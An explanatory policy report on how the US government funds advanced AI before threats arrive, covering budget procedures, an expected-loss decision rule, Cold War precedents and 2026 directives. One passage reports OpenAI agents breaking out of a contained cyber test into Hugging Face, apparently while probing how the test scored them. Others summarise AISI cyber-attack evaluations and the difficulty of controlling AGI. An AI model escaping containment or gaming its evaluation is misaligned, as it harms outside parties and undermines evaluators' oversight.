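# Government Funding of Advanced AI Ahead of Security Threats

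## What it means to fund AI capability before a threat arrives

Governments mostly buy things that can already be made, for needs that already exist. Occasionally they pay earlier, while the technology is unfinished and the threat is only forecast. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War largely because its scientists feared a German bomb, which never came. In the 1960s its missile and space programmes bought microchips before there was much of a commercial market for them. With artificial intelligence (AI), governments again have to decide whether to pay for the most capable systems, or for the means of building them, before they know what an enemy could do with such systems.

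Pre-funding means committing public money to a capability before the threat it addresses has materialised, or before anyone has confirmed that the threat is real. The definition depends on when the threat appears, not when the product does. In 2020 governments ordered Covid-19 vaccines that did not yet exist, but the virus was already killing people. Agencies' funding of coronavirus vaccine research in earlier years is a clearer example of pre-funding. An agency may also do both kinds of funding in the same year, paying for AI cyber defence after attackers have started to use AI and pre-funding work against AI-designed pathogens that nobody has yet seen.

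Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. A model drops out of the category when better ones appear, so a government that commits to funding "the frontier" for five years is committing to fund successively better models. Each model consists of its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model, given enough computers. Some developers let anyone download the weights (an open-weight model), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run the models, in practice specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

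Most of this is dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military or hostile purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps the owner to repair them and an intruder to get in. Dual-use technology usually has paying civilian customers, which makes it hard to establish additionality, the part of a result that would not have come about without the public money. If a state gives a company $1 billion towards a data centre that the company would otherwise have built two years later, the state gets the data centre two years sooner. If the company would have built it at the same time anyway, the state gains only whatever rights of use it wrote into the deal. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, so every claim about additionality rests on a disputable comparison.

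### Spending that looks similar

In ordinary procurement, the buyer can inspect the product and compare prices. An agency that buys chatbot licences for its staff is engaged in ordinary procurement, even if the chatbot is new. A purchase starts to become pre-funding when the contract pays a supplier to develop something it cannot yet deliver. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies are borderline cases.

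After an emergency begins, Congress can add money during the fiscal year through a supplemental appropriation. The Congressional Budget Office counts four laws in 2020 that supplied such money in response to the coronavirus. Lawmakers can also label spending an emergency requirement, which effectively exempts it from the usual budget limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process*. Funding for AI before a threat arrives rarely has that advantage, and it competes with pay, fuel and ammunition, whose uses are obvious.

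Industrial policy pays for growth, jobs or a larger domestic share of some market. The boundary between it and funding AI against a future threat is blurred, often on purpose, because a programme with two justifications can attract two sets of supporters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, describes governments that want computing capacity at home partly to support domestic firms and partly to keep access to it in a geopolitical dispute. One way to separate the motives is to ask what would count as failure. A growth subsidy fails if it produces no growth, but a defence may have been worth the money even if the threat never arrives, just as fire insurance is worth buying for a house that does not burn down. This makes pre-funding hard to audit, because its defenders can always say that the country was lucky to escape a real danger.

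### One dollar through the US budget

Take a dollar that the Pentagon would like to spend on AI computers in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

Funding AI capability before a threat arrives starts with a threat assessment. Intelligence agencies and military planners judge what rivals can do now or will soon be able to do, but there is no formula for turning that judgement into a sum of money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* ties the committee's recommendation to "increasingly aligned adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and, in the same passage, to thin munitions stocks and slow procurement.

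The next step is the budget request, which is only a proposal. The Constitution gives Congress the power of the purse and gives the President no explicit role in the budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2022). The President's role rests mainly on statutes. For 2027, the administration requested about $1.45 trillion for defence, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

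Congress then acts in two steps. First, an authorisation act creates or continues a programme and sets its terms. For most defence programmes, this act provides no money. Its typical wording, "there is authorized to be appropriated", means that a later law must provide the funds. The House passed its $1.15 trillion defence authorisation bill by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*), but that vote alone did not allow the Pentagon to spend any of that money.

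The spending power comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, which budget analysts call "budget authority", on a stated purpose. When Congress has not passed the yearly bills by 1 October, it can enact a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically holds agencies to the previous year's amounts. Fiscal 2027 opened under one that runs out on 11 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump's $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*, and the military spent the whole of fiscal 2025 under another. Stopgaps are especially awkward for pre-funding because a new programme, unlike an established one, has no previous year's funding to continue.

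Once the agency has budget authority, it can incur an obligation, which is a legally binding commitment such as a signed contract. It usually has one or several years to do so before the authority lapses. An outlay follows when the Treasury pays. Delivery, when the computers work and someone uses them, may come years after the obligation. Agencies also begin drafting a budget request more than a year before the fiscal year it covers, so the AI models that shaped the request will probably no longer be among the most advanced by the time the computers are running.

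### Why the published figures differ

Each step produces a figure, and press reports often treat these figures as interchangeable. In a hypothetical case, an agency requests $100 million for an AI programme and Congress appropriates $60 million. The agency signs a five-year contract with a ceiling of $200 million, obligates $10 million on the day of signing, and has paid $4 million by the end of the year. A headline could accurately use any of these five figures. The contract ceiling is the most that the agency may pay under the contract, and it does not require the agency to spend anything beyond what it has obligated.

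Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system, illustrates the gap between request and appropriation. The administration requested about $17.5 billion for 2027, according to MeriTalk, nearly all of it outside the yearly spending bills. The Senate committee's bill proposed $9.4 billion but had not become law.

Contract ceilings also distort international comparisons. Stanford HAI keeps its European and American totals separate because records for European framework agreements, which are multi-year umbrella contracts, typically give the maximum value rather than the amount spent. For the United States, its researchers could count the obligations in each transaction.

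### Reconciliation

The 2027 request sought its AI infrastructure money through a different process, a budget procedure called reconciliation. Most Senate bills need the votes of three-fifths of senators to end debate, but the law limits debate on a reconciliation bill to 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes reconciliation in two phases. Both chambers first adopt the same budget resolution, with directives that give named committees a dollar target and a period. The directives cannot dictate policy, so Congress cannot use them to require the armed services committees to spend the money on AI. The named committees then write the legislation, and the budget committees combine it into one bill. Since 1980 Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills and enacted 24, on average 148 days after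 the budget resolution.

Budget reconciliation changes how the money is legally classified. Reconciliation directives on spending cover only direct, or mandatory, spending, which a law provides without a yearly appropriation, and not the discretionary spending that the appropriations committees control, as an earlier Congressional Research Service report notes. Extra funds provided this way count as mandatory even for a programme that normally depends on yearly bills, because authorising committees wrote the provision, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to Budget Reconciliation* explains.

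The Senate's Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator may object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to another purpose, and overruling a valid objection takes three-fifths of the Senate. A reconciliation bill can supply billions for data centres, but any senator could challenge a clause on which safety tests the models there must pass.

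Republicans used reconciliation to add roughly $150 billion for defence in the 2026 budget cycle, and the administration asked for another $350 billion in 2027. The Pentagon argued that the procedure suits large, one-time investments in new technology. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular bill to provide what their committee's *Defense, 2027* describes as stable and predictable funding. For computing, the appropriators have the better argument. Building a data centre is a one-time cost, but its chips age within a few years and it always needs electricity, so a facility built with one-time money will fall behind without yearly funding.

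In any case, the bill lacked the votes to pass, and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure remained a request. The House's blueprint for the bill covered $60 billion for defence. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called its passage an open question (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported on 19 November that, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, many Republicans did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt.

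### Who pays for frontier AI now

Private companies and their investors provide most of the funding for AI, by a wide margin, though the usual figures measure different things. Stanford HAI counts private investment as financing rounds, such as venture capital and private equity, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. That excludes what large technology firms spend from their own revenue. The nearest measure of that spending is capital spending, which covers data centres and chips but also warehouses and other long-lived assets. According to the Stanford HAI report, the yearly capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has more than doubled since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google and Amazon spent the most in 2025.

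| Measure | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, world (Stanford HAI) | $344.7 billion | 2025 | Private financing rounds |
| The same, United States only | $285.9 billion | 2025 | Private financing rounds |
| US federal AI awards (Stanford HAI) | about $5.9 billion | 2024 | Obligations on grants, contracts and other transaction agreements |
| The same, cumulative | about $20.4 billion | 2013–24 | As above |

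Private investment and capital spending overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. AI developers mostly rent their computing from cloud companies, so an investor's dollar can pay rent on a data centre already counted as capital spending. Not all of the private investment is for frontier AI. The closest category, which combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, received $143.2 billion worldwide in 2025. The rest went to other areas, ranging from medical software to drones.

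Of the $5.9 billion in public funding in 2024, $5.05 billion was grants. Roughly four-fifths of the grant money came from the health department and the National Science Foundation, which mostly support university and medical research. Contracts made up $0.69 billion, and another $0.12 billion went through other transaction agreements, a contract form for research and prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules. The Department of Defense accounted for about three-quarters of the combined total for contracts and these agreements, or about $600 million. The federal database behind the contract figures omits classified contracts, so the true military total is higher by an unknown amount.

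The report compares twelve years of federal awards with one year of private investment, so a comparison within a single year is fairer. Stanford HAI's growth rate implies that US private investment in AI was about $110 billion in 2024, or $19 for every federal dollar. Adding any plausible amount for secret contracts would not close that gap. Public and private funding are harder to separate in China, where state-initiated guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

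When private money is this plentiful, a government that funds the same work can expect to achieve little that would not have happened anyway. Its money is more likely to make a difference where the market has no reason to pay, for instance for computers that can hold secret data or for defences against an attack that no customer has yet suffered. How much difference it makes then depends heavily on the funding instrument.

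In a government-directed project, such as the one that built the atomic bomb, the state sets the goal, hires or commands the people and owns the result. In a research programme, a public agency pays outside scientists and companies to work on problems it chooses, and accepts that many of these efforts will fail. In a purchase commitment, the state promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets stated terms. The supplier bears the cost of failure unless the state also pays along the way. A government can also own computing power itself, or help to finance it through loans and shares in companies. It then holds an asset that it can put to another use if the threat changes, as long as the chips are still worth running.

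## How a perceived threat becomes public money

When analysts judge that a hostile state could soon use AI to break into power grids, an official still has to decide whether preparing for that is worth $1 billion, or the $46 billion in the 2027 request for AI infrastructure. A simple calculation of expected loss can show what someone would have to believe to support a given sum, though it cannot settle the decision because most of its inputs are guesses.

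### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the threat materialises, L the loss it would then cause, and r the share of that loss that the new capability would prevent. Let q be the probability that the capability would exist anyway, for instance because companies would build it for their own customers, and let c be the cost to the public. Funding pays if

p × r × (1 − q) × L > c

The left-hand side is the loss that the public money prevents on average. The factor (1 − q) is additionality, written as a probability.

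Suppose, for illustration, that the threat has a one-in-five chance of arriving (p = 0.2), that the capability would prevent half the damage (r = 0.5), and that the spending is $46 billion (c). If nobody else would build the capability (q = 0), the loss has to exceed $460 billion for the spending to be worthwhile. If there is a 70% chance that companies would build it anyway (q = 0.7), the loss has to exceed about $1.53 trillion, which is more than the administration's defence request for 2027.

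| Probability of the threat (p) | Loss needed to justify $46 billion if q = 0 | Loss needed if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1.84 trillion | $6.13 trillion |
| 0.2 | $460 billion | $1.53 trillion |
| 0.5 | $184 billion | $613 billion |

Raising q from zero to 0.7 has the same effect as cutting the probability of the threat from 20% to 6%. An agency could therefore assess the threat accurately and still waste most of the money if it didn't check what the private sector was about to build.

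The rule is easy to abuse. Anyone who sets L high enough, say at the value of a whole economy, can justify almost any programme with a tiny p. The other terms offer some protection, since supporters must also explain how the purchase would prevent the loss. Passing the test shows only that the spending is better than doing nothing, and a cheaper programme against the same threat might be better still.

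The rule is too strict in one respect, because it requires the threat alone to justify the whole cost, c, even though a computer bought for defence can also forecast the weather. If the capability has uses worth b that do not depend on the threat, its benefit against the threat only has to exceed c minus b.

### The cost of waiting

Officials can usually delay funding until they see whether the threat appears, but late money may buy less or arrive after the damage is done.

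With the same numbers, q at zero and L at $1 trillion, funding now prevents $100 billion of loss on average and costs $46 billion, for a net gain of $54 billion. A government that waits spends the $46 billion only if the threat appears, which has a one-in-five chance. If late funding prevents a fifth of the loss, waiting is worth about $31 billion on average, so the government should fund now. If it prevents two-fifths, waiting is worth about $71 billion, so the government should wait, even though funding now also passes the basic test.

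In general, with r′ for the share of the loss that late money prevents and c′ for the later price, funding now is better than waiting if

p × (1 − q) × (r − r′) × L > c − p × c′

The right-hand side is what the government saves on average by waiting. A high q favours waiting. If q is 0.7 in the same example, funding now loses $16 billion on average, while waiting gains about $3 billion even if late funding prevents only a fifth of the loss.

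The calculation assumes that the government will notice the threat when it arrives, which is plausible for a rival's missile fields but less so for an intruder hiding in a hospital network. The calculation also assumes an all-or-nothing choice, but a government can spend a little on research first and decide on large spending later, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

### Three past threat estimates

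In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might yield extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling the ore from Czechoslovak mines. The U.S. government then provided an initial $6,000 for experiments. It committed large sums only after a British scientific committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible.

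The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project, which shrank to reactor research. The Allies learned this only later, from the Alsos mission, an intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies and searched for German scientists and their papers. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, recounted the search in *Alsos* (1947). In Strasbourg in November 1944 he read the files of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945 the mission reached a cave in the village of Haigerloch and found a small reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

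By the time Goudsmit read those files, the United States had committed much of the roughly $2 billion it spent on the bomb during the war, and the project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left in late 1944, but hardly anyone followed him. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States then used the weapon against Japan.

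Judged by the rule, the decision of 1941–42 was sounder than the estimate behind it. Defeat by a nuclear-armed Germany would have been an enormous loss, and q was close to zero because no company would have built a bomb for civilian customers. Late money would have bought nothing. Less favourably, the spending depended little on the threat once it was under way, and officials found a new purpose for the capability when the old one disappeared.

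The American reaction to Sputnik was a different kind of mistake. The satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal. The rocket that carried it mattered more, because Soviet engineers had tested the same design as an intercontinental missile that August. So part of the threat was real, but many Americans drew the much broader conclusion that their country had fallen behind in science generally. That November, an official panel urged President Dwight Eisenhower to build up the missile force and spend about $25 billion on fallout shelters, but he declined to fund the shelters.

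Eisenhower did accept other measures. In 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later funded the forerunner of the internet, and Congress created NASA and authorised about $1 billion for science teaching, student loans and fellowships. Much of this had value whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead. Unlike fallout shelters, trained teachers are still useful once the fear has passed.

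The "missile gap" came closest to pure error. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of deploying its first. John F. Kennedy campaigned in the 1960 presidential election partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind, though it was in fact ahead. In September 1961, using photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high.

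Air Force intelligence tended to give higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did, and the Air Force operated the long-range missiles that a higher estimate would justify. Secrecy made the error harder to correct. Eisenhower had pictures from U-2 spy planes that gave him reason to doubt the missile gap, but he could not publish them without revealing what the planes could photograph.

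The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Bargaining between the armed services and the White House influenced that number as much as any estimate did. The programme produced a working deterrent and gave the young microchip industry a large customer. It also took money and engineers that the country could have used elsewhere and gave Soviet planners a reason to build more missiles.

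Spending based on a wrong estimate can still produce something useful, but that does little to justify wrong estimates, because the benefit depended largely on what the money happened to buy. Research and education kept their value when the threat shrank, while the case for extra missiles depended on how many the adversary had.

### What tests and incidents show about AI

The evidence on AI threats, which is strongest for cyber attacks, is better than anything Eisenhower's critics had in 1957 because researchers can test the models directly.

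The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. It also tested the model on cyber ranges, which are multi-step simulations of an attack on a whole network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

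In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the new version completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that ends in the takeover of the full network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No model had passed that simulation before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

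Ten attempts is a small sample, and AISI was still building harder tests with active defences. A model that can take over an unguarded network may do much worse against one with alert staff. The results also inform only part of the decision rule. They raise the estimate of p because they show that a capable attacker could automate work that once took skilled people, but they do not provide an estimate of L or show that a government data centre would prevent such attacks.

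In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills that was supposed to be contained. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These agents seem mainly to have been trying to understand how the test scored them.

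No hostile state was involved, which complicates the case for public money. A stronger model may help against an enemy that has a strong one. But if the danger comes from developers who cannot contain what they build, funding more capable models could increase the expected loss, which would make r negative. The incident supports spending on containment and cyber defence much more clearly than spending on capability.

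The evidence is weaker for biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests, but these cannot establish whether models help beginners in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices used either AI models or the internet alone to attempt laboratory tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five).

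That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62, which would be a biosecurity concern. The trial rules out a dramatic effect on beginners from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one. It also doesn't show what later models could do, or how much any model could help a trained biologist.

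An official who applied the rule today would have reasonable grounds for a high p in cyber security, but p in biology would be very uncertain. The biological threat still matters because the loss from an engineered pandemic could be far greater. More trials of this kind would help reduce the uncertainty, and since they cost very little next to a data centre, they could be among the best purchases available.

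### When the warning comes from the seller

Much of the alarm about AI comes from companies that build it. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. When a company describes its product as a threat to national security, governments may conclude that the product is so powerful that they need to buy it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sets out the sceptics' case that Anthropic was exaggerating. The sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe.

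This objection has some weight, because the highest estimates of the missile gap also came from an organisation with something to gain. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and outsiders can check claims about cyber security. AISI sells no models, and its results support the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance, although it relies on developers for early access. The quiet after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence either way, because attackers need time to adopt a tool, defenders can use the same model, and an event with a 20% chance of happening over several years would usually not happen in the first few weeks.

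The conflict of interest matters more for q than for p. A company knows its own investment plans far better than any government, and if it hopes for public money, it has a reason to suggest that it would not build the capability otherwise. AISI's tests cannot correct this bias. Anthropic's security initiative is a sign that q is well above zero for some kinds of cyber defence, because a private firm was already paying for them.

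### Orders without money

Alarm about AI did reach the White House in 2026. What it produced first was instructions.

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave several agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also ordered a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to their most capable cyber models up to 30 days before wider release. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. Developers may see those assessments, but the public, which would pay for any response, will find them as hard to check as voters found the missile estimates in 1960.

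The order provides no new money. It directs the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing AI that detects software flaws. The only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order, which the Pentagon pays.

Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the military and the intelligence agencies. Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for secure AI computing facilities and a test range, and 120 days to speed up the purchase of advanced models from several vendors. He also told agencies to seek partnerships that could include security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". That phrase is the closest the memorandum comes to a test of additionality. The memorandum applies "subject to the availability of appropriations",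 a standard clause that means the computing roadmap will remain a plan until Congress funds it.

A chance to ask for the money came within three weeks, when the White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion supplemental request on 24 June. The war with Iran, which had begun in February, prompted the request. Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026) lists $21 billion for munitions, $17.3 billion for operations, $12.1 billion for classified programmes and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The White House did not name in the request the systems that the $5.1 billion would buy.

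Adam Lackey (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that none of this was dedicated to the AI software the June directives called for. He works for Onebrief, which sells AI-enabled planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the funding he argues for. Still, the mechanism he describes is plausible. Commands mostly pay for such software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover training, repairs and fuel. When the war drained those accounts, AI software had to compete with flight hours for funding.

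*War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, qualifies his account of the request. It tries to separate war costs from everything else, and attributes only about $0.5 billion of the cybersecurity and autonomy money to the war. It judges that the remaining $4.6 billion would probably go towards developing future capabilities. For the classified programmes, it attributes $1 billion to the war and the rest to other purposes. The paper admits that some of this is guesswork, but concludes that judgements about future conflicts shaped the defence request more than the war did.

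If they are right, the administration was using an emergency bill partly for pre-funding, and some of that money may well have been for AI. Lackey could still be right about the shortage he cares about, because money to develop a future system does not pay this year's software bill. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, added that the Pentagon had more than $100 billion unspent from the previous year's reconciliation bill. If so, the problem was partly which accounts held the money, not only the total.

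Congress was slow to act on any of it. In late October the White House was still asking for a package for the war and other priorities, by then worth $95 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *Iran War's Cost To American Taxpayers Grows To An Estimated $47.1 Billion* (2026). The Pentagon estimated that the war had already cost $47.1 billion, slightly more than the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure. In November Senate Republicans, still divided over reconciliation, turned to talks with Democrats, according to The Times of Israel's *Congress struggles to avert US shutdown as Iran war divides lawmakers* (2026).

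By 30 November none of the 12 yearly spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026). The White House had asked for exceptions in the next stopgap, including $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $21 billion for submarines, but the talks were about the war. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) described a 1 December proposal in which Democrats would accept billions for new weapons stocks if Republicans agreed to bar the new funds from offensive operations against Iran. Rosa DeLauro, who expects to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, wanted a stopgap lasting until mid-March. Under such a bill, the June directives would probably have to rely on existing money.

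On 4 October Trump announced another body to study the problem, the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, among the other members. The Force coordinates federal work on AI and will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, partly to serve as its point of contact with Clayton's group, as The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

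The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Its remit also includes threats to energy, farming and the water supply, Hindustan Times reported, and it may recommend legally requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. The timing is also awkward because the report is due in early 2027, about when the President normally sends Congress the fiscal 2028 budget request, which agencies started drafting before Clayton had the job.

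## One government-directed project

The government could fund and direct a single project to develop advanced AI. This is the opposite extreme from Clayton's Force, which will only coordinate. People who propose such a project usually cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program.

### How the Manhattan Project and Apollo worked

In 1942 President Roosevelt gave the Army Corps of Engineers the job of building an atomic bomb, and General Leslie Groves took charge that September. Groves soon obtained the top wartime priority rating, which let him claim steel, machinery and skilled workers ahead of other programmes. The government was the only customer, and success was easy to recognise because the bomb would either explode or not.

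Nobody knew which way of making the explosive material would work, so Groves paid for several at once. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium by three processes, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. This expensive duplication proved useful in 1944, when scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico found that the simpler of their two bomb designs would not work with Hanford's plutonium. They moved most of their effort to the harder design and kept the simpler one for uranium.

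Industrial contractors did most of the work. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and companies including Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the plants at Oak Ridge. By cost, the project was mainly a construction programme. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, estimates that Hanford and Oak Ridge took about 80% of the money and Los Alamos 4%.

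Few members of Congress knew they were funding an atomic bomb. The early money came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, because Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, thought defending the project before an appropriations committee would ruin its secrecy. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, a fifth of its final cost.

Apollo had a similar structure but worked in the open. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade, and Congress funded the programme every year. It had the highest national priority for materials, and from 1964 an Air Force general, Samuel Phillips, ran it for NASA. NASA hedged less than Groves had, comparing several ways of reaching the Moon and choosing one in 1962, in which a small lander would separate from the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. Boeing, North American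 Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lander.

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares both projects with the energy research the government funded after the 1973 oil embargo.

| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
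|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 14 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more in total than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but most observers consider it less successful. Its funding never reached the same intensity, and Stine also points to a difference in goals. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, specific goals with the government as the customer, while energy research had to produce a variety of clean technologies that private buyers would choose over oil.

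In this respect AI is closer to energy than to the atomic bomb. A secret code-breaking model could have a single government user and a clear test of success, but "leadership in AI" has no defined endpoint, and much of its value depends on millions of people and firms finding uses for it.

### When money can buy speed

A crash programme also needs a problem that more money can help solve faster. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) describe when this would be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as humans at every cognitive task. They call this period a "runway". It begins when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and the remaining questions are clear enough for a massively funded engineering effort to develop AGI within several years.

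Extra money does little until a problem has been divided into parts that engineers can solve. Levin and Maas suggest that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet divided the problem this way. They had largely done so by 1942. The paper describes this change as growth in the problem's "surface area", the extent to which many people can usefully work on it at once.

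Governments can misjudge when to start such a project. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency was pursuing something like AGI, with what Levin and Maas call a very primitive understanding of what that would involve.

They propose six signs that a field has reached the runway:

- Researchers can list the sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
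- They can estimate how much performance improves with more computing, data or training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare scientific insight.
- Several approaches to each bottleneck can go ahead in parallel.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed companies and governments act as if large sums would help.

In 2020 the paper judged that AI had probably not reached the runway. One of its main reasons was the last sign on the list, since no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid that much if anyone had made a convincing case.

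That evidence now favours the opposite conclusion, since investors have committed far more than Levin and Maas were looking for. The second and third signs are also much stronger now. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing on their present trends until 2030, though shortages of chips or power, or a loss of investor confidence, could interrupt them. If the goal is a larger model of the current type, frontier AI is on the runway, because a developer with more money can buy more chips and train a bigger model.

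AI is less clearly on the runway to AGI, because the first sign is still weak. Researchers disagree about which abilities are missing and what would count as having all of them. A government could therefore buy a predictable amount of computing without knowing whether it was enough to reach AGI.

Controlling advanced AI is a separate problem that needs its own lead time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that there is little scientific consensus on how hard it is to make systems more intelligent than humans do what their operators intend. Anthropic has acknowledged that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If progress on control still depends on new ideas while capability depends mostly on equipment, a crash programme will speed up capability more than control. The Manhattan Project's engineers did not face an equivalent problem,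 because the bomb could not pursue goals of its own.

### Proposals for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government AI project to a wide audience in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

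By December 2026 the government had ordered a voluntary arrangement for early access to powerful cyber models, which is far short of a merger. The forecast could still come true. It is also hard to falsify, because Aschenbrenner allowed for a relationship as loose as the one between the Pentagon and Boeing.

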